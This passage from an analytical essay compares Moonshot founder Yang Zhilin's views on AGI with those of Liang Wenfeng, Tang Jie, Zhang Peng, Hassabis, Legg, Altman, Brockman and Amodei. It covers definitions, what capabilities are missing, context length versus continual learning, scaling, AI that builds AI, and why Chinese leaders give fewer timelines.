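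In the Nvidia talk, Yang also added a third item to his list, clusters of agents working together. A cluster looks like an early form of L5, the organization, and Moonshot was building it while people still did much of the work that AI would do at L4. That fits his view that the levels don't have to come in order.

### Is intelligence like electricity?

Yang said in 2024 that in 50 years AGI would be a commodity like electricity. At AGI-Next he said that intelligence, unlike electricity, is not interchangeable, because one model's tokens differ from another's. He concluded that future models would need more "taste".

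Taken literally, the two remarks conflict. Buyers will take a commodity from any supplier, and in January 2026 he denied that models are interchangeable in this way. The difference in dates removes most of the conflict, since he could believe that models differ now and will be much alike by the 2070s. How much the differences matter also depends on the task. If two models can both find the duplicate order in the shop's records, the owner has no reason to care which one does it, but someone reading a novel would care which one wrote it.

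There is already some evidence that software companies can replace one model with another in their products, at least for work that is easy to check. Fortune reports that Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged basing one of its top products on Kimi K2.5. Yang has a commercial reason to stress taste, because a company selling a commodity can compete only on price. He may still be right that taste matters in writing and design, where buyers disagree about what is good.

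### What he says about risk

In the 2024 podcast that AI Proem summarizes, Yang called himself "cautiously optimistic" when asked how people had received Kimi. He was hopeful about AGI itself, which he thought could free people from working for money and let anyone direct a film or compose music. He saw a danger that a few people would end up controlling AI, and thought open models would help prevent this.

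That is hard to reconcile with his doubts about open models in the Tencent News interview the same year. Moonshot's open releases have since made the use of powerful models much more widespread, but they do less to spread the ability to build them. A developer also can't recall an open model that people have already downloaded and are misusing, a drawback he does not mention in AI Proem's summary.

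In 2025, just after Yang called AI an amplifier of civilization, the interviewer asked whether it might destroy human civilization. In The AI Corner's translation he answered, "I don't think so", then said that nobody could claim there was no risk, and that "we can do a lot of things" about it. The newsletter's heading, that AI won't destroy civilization, is firmer than his answer. *杨植麟称AI是文明放大器，风险不能说不存在*, a Chinese post by Nice科技AI (2026), has the remark about risk as 风险不能说不存在, "one cannot say the risk does not exist". The post is dated 29 November 2026, but the exchange matches the K2 interview so closely that it is probably an old clip.

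Yang divided what gives human life meaning into creation, experience and love. He expected AI to take over most creative work, but not to affect experience or love. He thought society would need years to find new ways for people to earn a share of what AI produces. This forecast for creative work is darker than the one in the podcast, where he expected AI to help everyone make films and music.

At AGI-Next, Yang quoted a conversation with Kimi to argue for continuing to develop AGI. In ChinaTalk's summary, the argument was that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilization, and that fear must not halt progress. Moonshot trained Kimi, so the model's answer is not independent support for Yang's view. The argument also covers only two options, continuing and giving up. Someone who worries about AI that trains AI could accept it and still want developers to slow down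 at that stage, or to let outsiders test each model before it trains the next.

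## How his view compares with those of other Chinese and Western lab leaders

In February 2024, Yang expected "a certain degree of AGI" within three years. This was sooner than the forecast of Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, who had long put AGI at least five to ten years away, according to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026). By October 2026, Hassabis was saying two to three years and Yang had stopped giving dates.

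The table compares Yang with three other Chinese leaders and five Western ones. Liang Wenfeng runs DeepSeek. Tang Jie founded Zhipu, and Zhang Peng is its chief executive. Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, Greg Brockman is its president, and Dario Amodei heads Anthropic. A dash means the statements compared here do not cover the question.

| Leader | What counts as AGI | What is still missing | When |
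|---|---|---|---|
| Yang | No test; AGI is a direction | Longer context, better agents, AI that trains AI | No current date |
| Liang | AI that can build its own successor | Continual learning | No current date; in July 2024, "two, five, or ten years" |
| Tang | No formal definition; one milestone is AI that can do a whole job | Memory, continual learning, combined senses, self-awareness | No date |
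| Zhang | Average human level across many abilities | Depends on the definition | No date, but "in all likelihood" achievable |
| Hassabis | Every cognitive ability of the human mind | Original thought | October 2028 to October 2029 |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI", able to do the thinking people typically do | – | Before 2028, with 65% probability |
| Altman and Brockman | A fuzzy term | – | Brockman: arguably now |
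| Amodei | Prefers "powerful AI", smarter than Nobel winners in most fields | – | 2026 or 2027 |

Some of these entries are better sourced than others. Liang's come mostly from a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, which OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* dates to 20 May 2026. The Low Down, which translated parts of the transcript, notes that Liang has not confirmed it, but it is probably genuine. In June, before the leak, a source told the South China Morning Post that Liang had repeatedly stressed AGI to investors at an online meeting in May. After the leak he was reportedly so angry that he paused a funding round, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which he would be unlikely to do over a forgery. Legg's figure comes from a Digg report of 25 November. Amodei's date is the weakest entry, because 程 gives no source for it.

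### An average person or Einstein

Among the Chinese leaders, Zhang Peng described the most usable definition of AGI. In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, he mentioned the view that AI becomes AGI once it reaches the average human level across various abilities. A lab can then work backwards from that level to the technical abilities a model needs. Zhang thought AGI was achievable as long as people didn't define it absurdly.

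Hassabis sets a much higher bar for AGI. He defines it as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, according to 澎湃新闻's *从"三到五年"到"两到三年"，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), and has proposed an "Einstein test" for it. In 程's version, a model learns only the science known before 1901 and has to derive the papers Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, gives a cut-off of 1911 and makes general relativity the target.

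Almost nobody alive in 1911 could have derived general relativity, so a model could match the average person at everything and still fail this test. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than the 15.5 trillion tokens Moonshot used to train K2, and the model might lack data rather than ability. Someone using Zhang's standard could announce AGI years before someone using Hassabis's, even if both were judging the same models, so the dates in the table are not all forecasts of the same event.

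Yang's vagueness is closer to OpenAI's current position. The company's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but its leaders now seem reluctant to commit to a criterion. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) also quotes him as calling it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Brockman's words were less definite than the headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*.

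Altman may go further. *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026) quotes him as calling AGI "an irrelevant marketing term" a few days before the launch, but the post comes from an account named hermes-bot and the quotation needs a better source. Amodei also avoids the word, but his replacement, "powerful AI", is more definite. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) lists what such AI would be able to do and says it could come as early as 2026.

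### Longer memory or continual learning

Yang and Liang disagree most clearly about what today's AI is missing. Liang told the investors that it already does better than people when it has complete instructions and all the background to a task, but nobody can supply all the background. If a manager asks for Xiao Wang to be fetched, an employee who has spent a couple of months learning how the company works knows who that is and where to find him, while an AI needs someone to write it all down.

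Yang's approach would be to give the model a longer context, but length may not be the main obstacle. Suppose a new employee reads and hears 50,000 words a day. Over 40 working days, that is 2 million words, or about 2.7 million tokens at the usual English rate of four tokens to three words. This is less than three times what Kimi K3 accepts, and less than 0.3% of the billion tokens Yang talked about in 2024.

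Liang wants continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from its work as a person does. In their first two months, an employee picks up skills and habits and forgets most of the rest. A model that has to consult a transcript of its earlier work for every task may have all the facts and still not have learned the job.

Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, a transcript of a panel at the AGI-Next conference in January 2026, offers some support for Liang's side. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that longer context often makes models "dumber". Yang Qiang, a computer scientist, said he had found in early experiments that too much memory could add noise and interfere with reasoning. Neither gave measurements. But Yang Zhilin had also said in 2024 that longer contexts would help only if accuracy kept up.

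Yang's approach has the great advantage of already existing, whereas Liang admitted that nobody in the world had found a method of continual learning that really works, and that none of DeepSeek's promising ideas had worked yet. One could test the two approaches by giving a model two months of a company's records and comparing its work with that of someone who joined two months ago. If the model did as well, continual learning would matter much less than Liang thinks.

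Tang wants very long context and better compression of knowledge as well as continual learning, according to ChinaTalk's translation of his own talk at AGI-Next. He compared the memory a model needs with a person's short-term, working and long-term memory, and added a fourth level for what humanity as a whole has recorded. He also thought self-awareness was possible and worth exploring, by which he partly meant that a model should be able to explain why it produced an answer and what its goals were.

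The Chinese leaders also disagree about images, video and the physical world. Tang called combining the senses a key priority for 2026. Liang considers images a useful component but doesn't include video generation or world models in his main route to AGI, although he expects AI to move into robots eventually. Yang's view was closer to Tang's at the start of 2024 and moved towards Liang's later that year, when he prioritised reasoning over a unified model.

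### Scaling, and AI that builds AI

Liang shares most of Yang's confidence in scaling. He told the investors that he saw no ceiling to scaling language models, and that DeepSeek had too little computing power to have come near one.

Tang is more sceptical of scaling. At AGI-Next he agreed that more data still brings gains, but asked whether they justify spending another one or two billion on training. He called brute-force scaling "the dumbest way" to raise the upper limit of intelligence. He proposed measuring "intelligence efficiency", the gain in intelligence for a given amount of resources, and predicted a paradigm shift in 2026.

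Yang and Tang disagree less than it seems. At the same conference, Yang recommended token efficiency and more efficient attention, which amount to intelligence efficiency. But he counts such improvements as part of scaling, while Tang presents them as a way to reduce the need for it.

Yang's view of AI that does AI research is more widely shared. Liang said that the first goal of each DeepSeek model is to be useful to DeepSeek, because a model that helps to build the next one is the fastest route to AGI. He said the models could not yet do this alone but were already very useful alongside people. Tang named "fully self-training" as one of four technical priorities in a July 2026 letter to Zhipu's staff, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026).

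Yang hopes self-improving AI will spare people from training agents field by field. Liang would similarly leave robots until models can improve themselves, because building robots by hand would take too much data and labour. But Liang says AI needs continual learning first, whereas Yang's argument requires only that AI be good at machine learning. Lin sided with Yang, perhaps without meaning to, when he said that automated AI researchers might not need much self-learning because training models could become a standard procedure. If he is right, AI could speed up research on continual learning without first being capable of it.

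Both founders also expect AGI to arrive gradually. Liang said that the process has "no critical point, but it is non-linear", since AI can accelerate AI research. Liang's description improves on Yang's, of AGI as a direction with no final step, because it allows for progress to become very fast without AGI arriving on a single day.

Yang and Liang disagree about taste, however. Yang argued in January 2026 that future models would need more of it. In May, an investor asked Liang whether taste in choosing research directions would still matter once AI could improve itself. Liang replied that AI had no shortage of taste and lacked only continual learning, and gave writing an essay as his example. Choosing research directions is a harder test of taste, and it matters more for AI that builds AI.

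### Is the split Chinese against Western?

The lab leaders' definitions of AGI don't divide into Chinese and Western camps. Zhang sets a behavioural standard, as Hassabis and Legg do, while Yang, like OpenAI, is reluctant to set one. The Chinese leaders also disagree about what is missing. Liang puts continual learning first, Tang has a much longer list, and Yang relies more on context than either.

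Chinese and Western leaders do differ on dates. None of the four Chinese leaders has a current forecast of when AGI will arrive, while Hassabis, Legg and Amodei all do, and Brockman thinks the AGI era may have begun. This difference is recent. In July 2024 Liang was willing to give numbers, telling a Chinese interviewer that AGI could take two, five or ten years and would come within our lifetimes. That range, from July 2026 to July 2034, was much less precise than Yang's forecast.

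Hassabis, by contrast, has quickly shortened his forecast. 澎湃新闻 reports that in April 2026 he thought AGI was very likely within five years and named computing power as the biggest bottleneck. In June he said three to five years, and in October two to three. Between June and October, the early end of his range moved from mid-2029 to October 2028, and the late end from mid-2031 to October 2029. 澎湃新闻 gives progress at Isomorphic Labs, his drug-discovery company, as one reason for the change. Better predictions of how drugs bind to proteins are impressive, but they are weak evidence that a system with every human cognitive ability is near.

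Unlike typical company heads, Hassabis and Liang both treat AGI as a research problem and see products as secondary. Hassabis wants to use AGI to work on physics, and Liang told investors that DeepSeek sells access to its models as a by-product of its research. According to ChinaTalk, Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google for its resources and came to feel constrained, whereas Liang still thinks a company can make money without giving up pure research. ChinaTalk also reports that Hassabis resigned from Google in August 2026, though 程 described him in October as Alphabet's chief scientist and DeepMind's chairman. The two men have similar motives but opposite habits in dating AGI's arrival, which makes it harder to attribute that difference to national temperament.

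### Why the Chinese leaders give fewer dates

Chinese lab leaders may give fewer timelines partly because people ask them less often. OODA Loop observes that Chinese AI founders, Yang among them, tend to avoid the media. Hassabis was able to give three estimates in seven months because he gave at least three interviews. When Zhang Peng said that the real question about AGI was how long it would take, an American podcaster would probably have asked him for a year, but his interviewer moved on to whether AGI was like ultimate truth in science.

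This can't be the whole explanation, because someone did ask Liang how long AGI will take. In the leaked transcript, he answers that Chinese models could match foreign ones within a year or two, perhaps in 2026, but that this would still not be AGI, which must at least be able to learn continually. He gives no forecast for AGI, though he does predict that a shortage of Chinese chips will last about three years and probably be over in five.

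Of the possible explanations, limited computing power has the best-supported premise. Lin estimated at AGI-Next that the United States has ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China, and said serving existing customers uses up most of Alibaba's. Liang thought training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 200,000 of Huawei's latest chips, but Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000, or 8% of that.

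But a chip shortage doesn't explain why a founder would give no date at all, since he could give a later one. Yang and Liang both gave numerical estimates in 2024, when American export controls already restricted their chip supply, and Liang complained about those controls in the same interview. The shortage may make timing harder to predict because it depends partly on decisions in Washington, but no founder discussed here gives that as his reason for not giving a date.

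Official caution is a less well-supported explanation. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* describes China's official statements as more careful than American ones and much less concerned with AGI as a concept. A founder who depends on the government's goodwill might well follow that lead. Yet the term "AGI" is evidently acceptable, since Zhipu, which serves state customers, helped host a conference called AGI-Next in Beijing, and Tang put AGI research ahead of short-term sales in his July letter. Officials might still dislike predicted dates for AGI, but there is no direct evidence that they have discouraged anyone from giving one.

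Investors could push lab leaders either to give an early date for AGI or to avoid giving one. Song-Chun Zhu, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, said in the same Geopolitechs article that most people at companies who talk about AGI use the term to raise money. If so, a company seeking funds should want an early date, as Yang may have in February 2024. A listed company has more to lose from a missed date, and Zhipu listed in Hong Kong shortly before AGI-Next, while Moonshot was preparing to list. That would fit the timing for Zhipu, but Yang had already dropped his dates in 2025. Liang raised 50 billion yuan in May 2026, including a large sum of his own, without promising investors AGI by any particular year, which counts against any simple link between raising money and giving dates.

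The founders' own reasons are more modest. Liang is waiting for a research result that nobody knows how to produce, and Yang doesn't think there is a final step that could be given a date. Neither reason is especially Chinese. Brockman also thinks AGI has no clear boundary, but he still welcomed everyone to the AGI era.
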